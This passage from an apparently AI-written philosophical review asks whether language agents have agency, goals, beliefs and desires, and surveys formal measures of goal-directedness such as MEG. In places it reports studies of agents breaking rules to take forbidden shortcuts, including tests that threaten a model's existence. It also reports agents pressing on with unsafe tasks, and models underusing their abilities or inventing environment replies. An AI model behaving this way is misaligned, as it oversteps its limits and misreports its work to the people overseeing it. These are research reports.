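Barandiaran and Almendros are less critical of language models on interactional asymmetry. A language model does nothing until it receives a prompt, but each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Memory, planning and tools extend this loop, so a language agent partly sets the conditions for its own later behaviour. They compare the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. They still conclude that such a system is not an agent, because it has no individuality or norms of its own.

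The agents of late 2026 recover from their own mistakes during long programming tasks, so it is no longer true that models never notice their mistakes unless someone asks. That observation was offered as one sign that models lack norms. The change weakens the claim that the lack of norms shows in behaviour, but it does not affect the claim that the norms came from outside.

Butlin also denied in 2022 that plain language models are agents, but based this on how they learn. During pretraining, a model predicts the next word of a text that already exists. Its prediction doesn't change the next input, so it cannot learn to exploit the effects of its outputs. When people later use the model to write, its words do become part of its input, but it hasn't been trained to take advantage of this.

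Butlin returned to the question in "The agency in language agents". In the abstract, listed on the philosophy site PhilPeople, he suggests that language agents may not be agents at all, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, he now gives graded verdicts. He regards a chatbot without fine-tuning as a borderline case, with the verdict depending on whether its ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt is systematic enough.

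For chatbots trained by reinforcement learning on people's ratings, such as ChatGPT, his answer is a qualified yes. People rate the complete reply, so training can favour an early word because it leads to a better reply. But this training covers only one prompt at a time. Suppose a user asks for a travel plan without giving a budget. Like action Y, asking about the budget would bring little reward now but lead to a much better plan in the next turn. If training stops at the end of the first reply, it doesn't reward the chatbot for the better plan. The chatbot may still ask, because raters like such questions or because people ask them in the training text, but it has not learned to ask because doing so leads to a better plan. Rewarding whole conversations would remove this limit.

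### Language agents

According to the slides, Butlin counts the residents of Smallville as agents because memory, reflection and explicit lists of goals let them learn which actions are useful. He is most confident about Reflexion, a design in which a language agent reviews its attempts and uses the lessons in later ones. If it failed to open a door because it had left the key behind, it can note this and fetch the key next time. He separately argues that an agent in this sense need not have desires.

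In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil set a somewhat different threshold. A system's history, adaptive repertoire and environment must always influence both its actions and its goals, and its actions and goals must in turn influence all three. A Smallville resident does well on actions but less well on goals, because its reflection works on its memories and leaves the goals its designers gave it unchanged.

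*Instrumental Choices* (2026) offers evidence on whether language agents respond to instrumental value. Its benchmark gives agents realistic tasks in which breaking a rule would help them succeed. Violations were rare, and became more common mainly when the forbidden shortcut was more useful or the task was impossible without it. Raising the stakes of the task, or suggesting that the model's existence was under threat, had less effect. We would expect this pattern from a system that is sensitive to what an action contributes to its task, but the experiment cannot show whether the sensitivity came from reinforcement learning or from text about people who take shortcuts. The paper reports no direct evidence that the agents were planning coherently against their users.

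The other experiment suggests the opposite. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx". They tested five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, in three interactive environments and found that models could keep acting even when the prompt told them to ask for clarification. A person might also guess what to do from the surroundings, so this alone does not show that the models lacked a goal. But the researchers also followed seven models through fine-tuning and found that attention to the task description generally fell while attention to the current observation rose. They suggest that the situation often makes the demonstrated response easy to predict, so a model can learn it without relying much on the task. Such a model resembles the network that copies action Y. An assessor should therefore change the task but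 not the surroundings, and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Butlin agrees with Barandiaran's group that an agent's activity must be able to succeed or fail by some standard, but they disagree about where that standard can come from. Butlin thinks learning from feedback creates a standard, no matter who chose the feedback. DQN made certain moves because they led to higher scores, so in his view raising the score is its goal. Barandiaran and Almendros think the score matters only to DQN's designers.

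A norm cannot be disqualified just because it came from outside, since people learn many of their norms from parents and teachers. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an individual can internalise a social norm, and that success or failure then affects the individual in some way. A defender of AI agency could compare this to reinforcement learning, which preserves habits that bring reward and removes others. The comparison holds for the habits, but winning or losing a game does not affect how well the computer runs. Once training ends, the results no longer change the habits either.

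An AI agent that had to earn money to pay for its own computing would be more like the bacterium, because it would stop running if it stopped earning. But the server would keep working for other customers, whereas a bacterium's parts break down when it dies. Whether that difference matters depends on how literally one takes the biological model.

The learning-based conditions are more useful for predicting what an AI system will do. A system that has learned to give up a reward now for a larger one later may do the same in other situations, whether or not it maintains itself. The organisational conditions are more relevant to whether anything can be good or bad for the system.

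### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Most of the researchers behind the next argument work at Google DeepMind. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, hold that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of choices that an observer makes before testing it. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, but treat adaptation as a separate condition, which makes four. Each, they argue, depends on a choice:

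- **The boundary.** When someone uses a stick, an observer may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the environment. Similarly, the "agent" in a game-playing program may be the whole neural network or only its last few layers. Which strategy is optimal can depend on this choice.
- **The source of action.** Researchers can search a causal model for agents, but what they find depends on which variables they put in the model.
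- **The goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A rock may have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees may have the goal of doing so. Even a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does, because no other behaviour would have earned more.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It is not adaptive if the rule itself has to change.

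The argument about boundaries is weaker than it looks because it depends on the assumption that an observer chooses the boundary, which Barandiaran and colleagues deny. On their account, a bacterium's boundary follows from which processes depend on one another. A stick is not part of the person holding it, because it stays unchanged when nobody holds it. Barandiaran and colleagues concede more on interactional asymmetry, admitting that it is often up to the modeller whether something counts as a change in the conditions of an interaction or as part of the interaction. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame.

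Even if all four points are right, agency does not become arbitrary. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and anyone can measure both. Butlin's verdict on chatbots likewise depends on what counts as one output. If one output is a single token, then training on ratings taught the chatbot to choose outputs for their later effects. If one output is a whole reply, it did not, because each reply was rated immediately and did not affect the next prompt. Both statements are true, and together they describe the chatbot in more detail than the word "agent" does.

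The comparison with speed is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. Still, some frames for agency are clearly worse than others. If a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, the heating should run for longer when someone opens a window in winter, and with a working thermostat it does. Saying that a broken thermostat aims to output 20 degrees predicts nothing beyond what it was already doing. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose between frames, and formal measures of goal pursuit make such comparisons exact.

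When several frames predict equally well, the assessor should state which frame the verdict assumes and repeat the test under the others. Many verdicts will not change. A rock, for example, fails Butlin's test wherever the assessor draws its boundary, because no part of it learns. The verdict on the Smallville party planner depends more on the boundary, because the planner can learn from one day to the next only if its memory stream is included. Otherwise it is just a language model with fixed weights.

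## Measuring goal pursuit from behaviour

Ascribing a goal to a thermostat helps to predict its behaviour when it works but not when it is broken. Researchers have turned such comparisons into calculations that don't require access to a system's internals. The four best-known calculations measure goal-directedness, which a system must have to be a minimal agent. It is a separate question whether success at predicting a system shows that it has real beliefs.

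### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system. A device description is a rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does. An agent description is a goal plus the assumption that the system usually does whatever best achieves it. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because anyone who says it "wants" to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network in DeepMind's AlphaGo, which can choose good Go moves without searching ahead, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights.

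The procedure takes a record of observations and actions, a stock of device rules and a stock of goals. For each rule and each goal, it calculates how probable the recorded actions would have been. It then takes a weighted average over the rules, D, and another over the goals, A. If the observer starts out thinking "agent" and "device" equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

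Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could depend only on the cell in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move. The goals were the balloons. In the table, a lower prediction error (the negative logarithm of D or A) means a better description.

| Path | Error as device | Error as agent | Probability of "agent" |
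|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

One limit of the method is that it compares only two options, so it favours the one that fits better even when both fit poorly. It rated the random path 92% likely to come from a device, though no device rule predicted the path well.

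### How priors and the list of goals affect the result

The observer's contribution is easier to see in a simplified example. Suppose an observer watches ten actions, each with a probability of 0.9 under the agent description and 0.7 under the device description. The probability of all ten is then 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 under the agent description and 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028 under the device description. If the observer gives the two descriptions equal priors, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.349 / (0.349 + 0.028), or about 0.93.

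A more sceptical assessor might start from a prior of 0.1, because few systems of this kind have turned out to be agents. The same ten actions then give

(0.1 × 0.349) / (0.1 × 0.349 + 0.9 × 0.028) ≈ 0.58

After ten more actions like these, the sceptic's figure rises to 0.94 and the first assessor's to 0.99. Disagreement about priors therefore matters most when the assessors have seen few actions.

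The list of goals can matter more. The figure of 0.9 assumed that the assessor had thought of the right goal and no other. Suppose instead that the system can move in four directions, that a wrong goal gives each observed move a probability of only 0.25, and that the assessor gives every goal on the list equal weight. With equal priors for "agent" and "device", ten actions give:

| Goals on the list | Probability of "agent" |
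|---|---|
| The right one | 0.93 |
| The right one and 3 wrong ones | 0.76 |
| The right one and 99 wrong ones | 0.11 |
| Only wrong ones | 0.00003 |

When the right goal is among a hundred candidates, observing ten more actions raises the probability from 0.11 to 0.60. If the right goal is missing, more evidence makes the mistake worse. Similarly, when the agent description of the triangle that changed balloons allowed only one goal per path, its error rose from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device description did better.

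The choice of device rules matters too. A rule that could respond to the triangle's exact position could reproduce the direct run to the balloon, square by square. Orseau and colleagues' general version guards against this by halving a rule's prior for each extra bit of length. A table of moves for every square is longer than "reach the magenta balloon". But length depends on the language used to write the rule, and Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

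### Changing what actions do

Behaviour can also fit a goal perfectly by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but would not grow if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

The main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap, so a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change should start trying to go left.

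The full procedure has four steps:

1. List the variables (here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets cheese) and the mechanism behind each one. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds of where the cheese is.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, let the mouse learn of the change, and record whether its decision rule changes.
3. Separate ends from means by cutting links. If position no longer affects whether the mouse gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so position was only a means. It responds to changes in the odds of finding cheese even though nothing further depends on the cheese, so cheese is an end.
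4. Check that these responses stop when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. If they do, the mouse was responding for the sake of the effects.

The output is a diagram that marks the decisions, the goals and which of them belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct if agents learn of every change and always choose optimally, and if the experimenter can alter every mechanism at will. Few real settings come close to these conditions, but a software simulation might.

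For Kenton and colleagues, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether the assessor includes its design process. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, most systems trained by reinforcement learning are not agents by themselves once training has stopped, but are agents when assessed together with their training process. Butlin, by contrast, counts such a system by itself as an agent because of its past learning.

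Language agents may be an exception. An assessor could swap the effects of two commands and describe the change in the instructions. If the agent then swaps its use of the commands, it has adapted without retraining, and the assessor can count it as an agent without including the training process.

Ryan Carey raised a harder problem in a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarises the paper of the same name. To apply the definition to a physical system, someone has to decide what counts as a decision rule, and it is unclear whether a spinal reflex does. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution. This keeps the definition consistent, but it implies some agency behind almost anything that selection or design has shaped. Everitt hoped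 to define "proper agents", which adapt by themselves. He said the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, whether or not anyone could run the algorithms in practice.

The result also depends on which variables the assessor lists. If the list leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. If a robot and a person share a goal, the procedure merges them into one agent.

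In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether a system's internal states can be consistently read as beliefs about a partly hidden environment in which it is solving a problem, regardless of how the system was created. A drawback is that even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation, which then includes imaginary actions.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

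Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

The inputs are the system's policy (its probability of taking each action in each situation), a model or simulation of its environment, and a utility function U that says how good each outcome would be. A system might pursue U well or badly, so the procedure considers every average utility that a system could achieve. For each of these, it finds the most random policy that achieves it, in order to assume as little as possible about the system beyond its competence. It then picks whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does. In the paper's notation:

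MEG_U(π) := max_{π^maxent ∈ Π_U^maxent} E_π [ Σ_{D ∈ **D**} ( log π^maxent(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π, and Π_U^maxent is the set of most-random policies. **D** is the set of decisions, Pa_D is the information available at decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm scores the prediction based on the goal and the second scores a random guess.

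Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average score, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

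A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its consistent failure is not due to chance either. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, reaching 6.93 for ten such choices, so raw scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.

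If the goal is unknown, the procedure can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. The search may miss that function, in which case the reported score is too low.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in a simulated world of 40 squares, where the system had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they made its policy more random, both scores fell toward zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to up to four. The score for the official goal fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score with an unknown goal stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest goal squares, so it seemed to be aiming for those in particular.

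MEG is always zero for outcomes that a system cannot affect. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, go further and measure agency by a system's influence over what it will later observe, because they consider goal-directedness alone too thin a concept.

MEG cannot always distinguish means from ends. If the mouse's choices affect its dinner only through where it ends up, its MEG score for position will be at least as high as its score for dinner. An assessor can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the long-term outcome. But to learn which outcome the mouse wants for its own sake, the assessor would need to cut links like the one between position and dinner, as Kenton and colleagues do.

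Like the other measures, MEG depends on the choice of variables. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would be uninformative. The score can also be misleadingly low if the chosen variables leave out the outcome that matters to the system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. The calculation may also be impractical for large, complicated environments.

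### Does a language model use the abilities it has?

A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor sense of smell, or it may not want cheese very much. MEG gives it 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate lack of ability from lack of effort. They compare a model's performance on a task with what it would achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

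GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, even if they are too poor for the task, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

They used a text-based world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. The four tasks combined abilities that the researchers also tested separately:

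| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random changes to 20% of its actions and distracting passages from Wikipedia | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
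| Combined | Do all this without being told the heights | All of the above |

For the information-gathering task, the researchers used simulation to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. They took the errors the model made when its only job was to estimate a height, added them to the true heights, and worked out which two blocks the model would then have chosen. Suppose there are four blocks, and towers of two random blocks average 15 cm. If the simulated towers average 16.8 cm but the model's actual towers average 15.9 cm, its score is (15.9 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.5.

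Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and subtask. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall may have been due to chance. Models fell short most clearly when gathering information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

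The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. The score also differed from task performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so their scores were lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

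A low score could have other explanations. Models often do worse with long prompts, but Gemini models generally still did better than on the whole task when the researchers led them through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation. A model might not understand how the subtasks fit together, though the transcripts showed that the models nearly always did. It might also be pursuing a competing goal. For example, developers may train models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurement.

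A score well below 1 is stronger evidence than a score near 1, because it shows that the model had an ability and did not use it. A score near 1 can be misleading. If the model is equally careless when someone tests its abilities separately, that test underestimates what it can do, and the model seems to be trying harder than it is.

The eight models are now far behind the best. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. Agents from late 2026 finish much longer tasks, so they presumably give up less easily. But this is a guess about effort based on performance, and the measure is meant to separate the two.

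A later study, *Just Do It!?* (2025), found that agents that operate a computer pursued goals too single-mindedly. It tested them on tasks where carrying on was unsafe, unreliable or impossible, and on average they showed an intention to carry on in 80.8% of cases. Two small models completed these tasks in only 21.1% and 17.7% of cases, which the study attributes to limited ability rather than better judgement. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because an agent can be careless about how it pursues a goal and still fail to drop it when it should.

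### Many goals fit the same behaviour

If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that wants cheese behaves just like one that likes the right-hand side. Abel and colleagues pointed out that any behaviour fits some goal.

The first three measures each limit this problem differently. Orseau and colleagues can give complicated goals less weight. MacDermott and colleagues can exclude the system's own actions from the outcomes that count as possible goals. Kenton and colleagues can change the situation, for example by moving the cheese to the left. If the mouse follows it, a preference for the right-hand side no longer explains the mouse's behaviour.

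No finite set of tests can rule out every alternative goal, because two goals that lead to the same action in every situation tested may lead to different actions in the next one. An assessor should therefore choose tests in which the most important goals would lead to different actions. For a coding agent, this might be a task where a program can pass its tests without working, which distinguishes the goal of passing tests from the goal of writing working software. MacDermott and colleagues also think that evidence from inside a system could help, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural and internal evidence in a grid world.

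### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a score shows only how well an observer's formal model fits a system. The paper directs several arguments at MEG.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that MEG is too permissive. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese in the best possible way. In another, the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. But MEG gives a score of zero in both cases. If every choice leads to the same utility, the most random policy that achieves it is to choose at random, so the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than a random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard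 acknowledge the zero for the maze without cheese, but object that zero is also the highest score possible there. That is a reason to test the mouse in a different environment. MacDermott and colleagues, who proposed MEG, say that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence and not the lack of a goal.

The argument from granularity is stronger. An observer can always describe a goal more specifically, and decides where to stop. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. An assessor can test any particular pair of descriptions, for example by offering the mouse bread, but cannot list every possible description in advance.

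This shows that the observer chooses what to measure. Once the utility function, the available actions and the environment are specified, however, anyone who applies the formula to the 80% mouse will get 0.19. Orseau and colleagues' method is more subjective, because two observers with the same data and the same list of goals may start from different priors. With either method, a claim that a system is "highly goal-directed" is incomplete without the goal and the alternatives used for comparison.

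Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the measures treat everything around the system as a passive environment. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and working out the best strategies quickly becomes infeasible as the number of possible decisions grows. An assessor can hold one mouse's policy fixed and measure the other's, which is reasonable if the first mouse isn't learning or reacting to the second's strategy. If both adapt, as negotiating AI agents might, this simplification could give a wrong result. But this is a difficulty in calculating the score, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

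They accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. They also allow that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory handle some of the cases they raise, because it takes a system's abilities into account. They propose observing agents in realistic simulations and looking for features such as persistence, without first defining the agents' goals. Simulations would make it easier and safer to change the effects of an agent's actions. But an observer who reports that an agent persisted has to say what it kept trying to bring about, which means proposing a goal.

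## What beliefs, desires and intentions require

An observer may predict where a mouse will go by supposing that it wants cheese. Whether it really wants cheese depends on what a desire is, and philosophers' theories of desire differ mainly in how much they require inside the system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied such theories to the residents of Smallville and concluded that a language agent can have beliefs and desires according to almost all of them. The resident who planned the Valentine's Day party would then literally want the party to go well.

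### The main theories

Dispositionalism identifies beliefs and desires with tendencies to act. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Carrying an umbrella therefore doesn't show that someone expects rain unless they also want to stay dry. Because beliefs and desires are defined in terms of each other, an assessor has to find a whole set of them that fits what the system does and what it would do in other circumstances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the party planner has beliefs and desires on this account, and that even a simple reinforcement learner might if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that served its goals.

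Interpretationism starts from someone trying to make sense of the system. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out what the speaker means and believes at the same time. In his view, there is nothing more to the speaker's beliefs than a fully informed interpreter could learn. Dennett's intentional stance belongs to the same tradition. Davidson also linked belief to language, which counts against animals having beliefs but not against the party planner, which talks to its neighbours in English. An observer would struggle to explain what the planner's many conversations had in common without attributing to it the goal of holding a party.

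Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes and effects. David Lewis proposed collecting the commonplaces of everyday psychology, replacing the mental words with variables and looking for states that fit. A tiny part of the result might be:

There are states B and D such that seeing dark clouds tends to cause B, and B and D together tend to cause taking an umbrella.

By one standard, beliefs and desires are the states that make everyday psychology's full list of claims about them true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the party planner meets this standard almost by design, because its software uses stored observations and goals to guide its plans in the way everyday psychology would lead us to expect. They are less confident that it meets the standard set by psychofunctionalism, which takes the list from a scientific theory of human cognition. A language agent works so differently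 from a human brain that it may not fit such a theory. Critics call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic, since intelligent aliens with unfamiliar brains might fail its standard too.

Representationalism requires internal states with content. Jerry Fodor set three conditions:

1. The states have meanings that allow them to be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied.
2. They have causal powers.
3. The generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them.

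A sentence in the party planner's memory stream seems to meet the first two conditions, because it has a meaning and affects what the planner does. Fodor held that people think in an inner "language of thought", and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for language agents this language is English.

The third condition needs more checking, because software could store the sentence "You want the party to succeed" and never use it. The planner must usually act as someone with the stored beliefs and desires would. Perrier and Bennett warned that a language model may contradict its own memory, and an agent that did so often would fail Fodor's test. The theories may favour language agents in general, but the assessor still has to test each agent.

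A language model without a memory stream is a harder case. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. A model might represent that a bridge is closed but have no stable disposition to act on that. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence of representations but consider it debatable whether these amount to beliefs. One reason for doubt is that a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

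### Conditions for belief that allow degrees

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, warns against assuming that a belief must be exactly like a human one. He adopts conditions that Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak proposed in 2022:

- The system's information is sufficiently separate from its motivation. To varying degrees, the same piece of information can combine with other information and with different motives.
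- The information has some structure, typically with parts that stand for objects or properties.
- The system is sensitive to new information, groups together what it learns about the same object or kind of situation, and adjusts its states when the evidence changes.

The Q-learner in the two-step example does not meet the first condition. It stores the value 9 for action Y, a number that combines where Y leads with how good it is to be there, so the learner could not use it to pursue a different goal. A model-based learner such as R-Max stores separately that Y leads to the second state, and it could use this information whether its goal was to reach that state or avoid it. But if it represents that state only by an arbitrary number, with no parts standing for objects or properties, it does not meet the second condition. Dung thinks it is conceivable that some present-day or near-future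 model-based systems meet all the conditions.

The party planner does better on structure, because its memories are sentences. If it learns that a neighbour is allergic to nuts, it could use that fact to choose a cake for the party and, later, to recommend a restaurant. It is less certain that the planner can adjust its beliefs. If a guest accepts the invitation and then cancels, the memory stream may contain both messages, but the planner has revised its belief only if it now expects one guest fewer.

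### Intentions as commitments

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman explained that an intention commits an agent by ending deliberation and limiting later plans. Suppose the party planner decides to hold the party at five o'clock. If it intends this in Bratman's sense, it stops comparing five with six unless something important changes. It also turns to questions that the decision raises, such as who will bring the food. If someone invites it to dinner at five, it treats the dinner as ruled out without weighing the two events against each other. Bratman thought that people need such commitments because they have little time to deliberate and other people have to plan around what they will do.

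A chess program that recalculates the best move every turn could have something like beliefs and desires without any intentions. It may follow the same strategy for ten moves, but only because the best move each turn happens to fit it. The residents of Smallville have a better candidate for intentions, because the software writes their plans into the memory stream and those plans guide the rest of the day, though a resident can revise them in response to events.

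A stored plan may be only a prediction or a suggestion, rather than an intention. For example, an AI planner might have invited guests to a café for five o'clock. To test whether it has formed an intention, an assessor could mention that six would be very slightly more convenient. A planner with an intention should usually keep to five, but it should reconsider if it learns that the café will be closed. If it reconsiders the time after every message, it has no commitment to the plan. If it ignores the closure, it has a commitment but manages it badly.

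### Radioman

Butlin accepts that the residents of Smallville are agents and that they represent their goals. He thinks this brings them a step closer to having desires than animals or ordinary reinforcement learners, whose goals are only implicit in their rewards, but he denies that it is enough. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* set out his argument, which starts from a case by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on a radio whenever he sees one that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good in having the radios on. The state combines with his beliefs to produce behaviour, as a desire would, but it is unconnected to anything else he cares about.

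Butlin concludes that a desire needs a richer role, and he adds two conditions. First, the system must use the desire in practical reasoning, which succeeds when the chosen actions serve the system's aims and fails when they don't. Language models first learned to predict text, so it is an open question whether they also learned to reason in this way. Second, the system must acquire and change its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. For example, people who are frustrated by wanting incompatible things can come to give one up. The residents of Smallville fail this second condition because their reflection never revises their goals.

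Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini handle Radioman differently, drawing on Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that an agent may be genuinely attracted to an action when it reaches the action by reasoning from its basic goals, and not when it acts from habit or compulsion. So the party planner would be attracted to inviting its neighbours, because it reasoned that a party needs guests. This suggestion is less helpful for the basic goal itself. Radioman could reason well about how to reach a distant radio, and his urge to turn it on would be just as strange.

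Butlin's conditions have support from outside the debate about AI. Quinn devised Radioman as a case about human action. In 2017, years before anyone built Smallville, Butlin argued in "Why Hunger is not a Desire" that desires differ sharply from basic drives such as the drive for food. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent.

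However, Shea's argument supports some parts of the conditions more strongly than others. It favours mechanisms that make an agent's states cohere, but it doesn't obviously require that those mechanisms produced each desire. For example, a blow to the head might leave a woman with a sudden wish to learn the cello. If she saves for lessons, enjoys practising and gives up another hobby to make time, most people would say that she wants to play, even though an injury caused the wish. Butlin could reply that her later choices show the right process at work. The test would then be what happens to a desire after it appears, and an agent whose designers wrote its first goals could still pass.

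People also have desires that never fit with the rest of what they want. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave a cigarette still wants one, in the ordinary sense. The Radioman example may therefore show that he has no reason to turn on radios, but he could still want to. If an assessor only needs to predict what Radioman will do in a shop full of radios, his bare disposition to turn them on and his accurate beliefs can be enough. Butlin's richer conditions are more relevant to whether it would be good for him to succeed.

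An assessor could test an agent by giving it two conflicting goals, such as holding a party and spending the same evening studying. If the conflict repeatedly leads to failure and the agent never adjusts either goal, the goals are probably separate instructions in a file. The goals Voyager sets itself in Minecraft all serve a final goal its designers wrote, which includes becoming the best player in the world. This gives its goals some unity, but it does not show that Voyager could revise the final goal if it led to constant failure.

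### Do planners act for reasons?

Butlin is more willing to say that AI systems act for reasons than that they have desires. He argues that model-based reinforcement learners act for reasons because they represent, and act on, "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". In the two-step example, R-Max can learn that action Y leads to a state where action Z gives a reward of 10. R-Max represents this fact, which favours Y, and chooses Y because of it.

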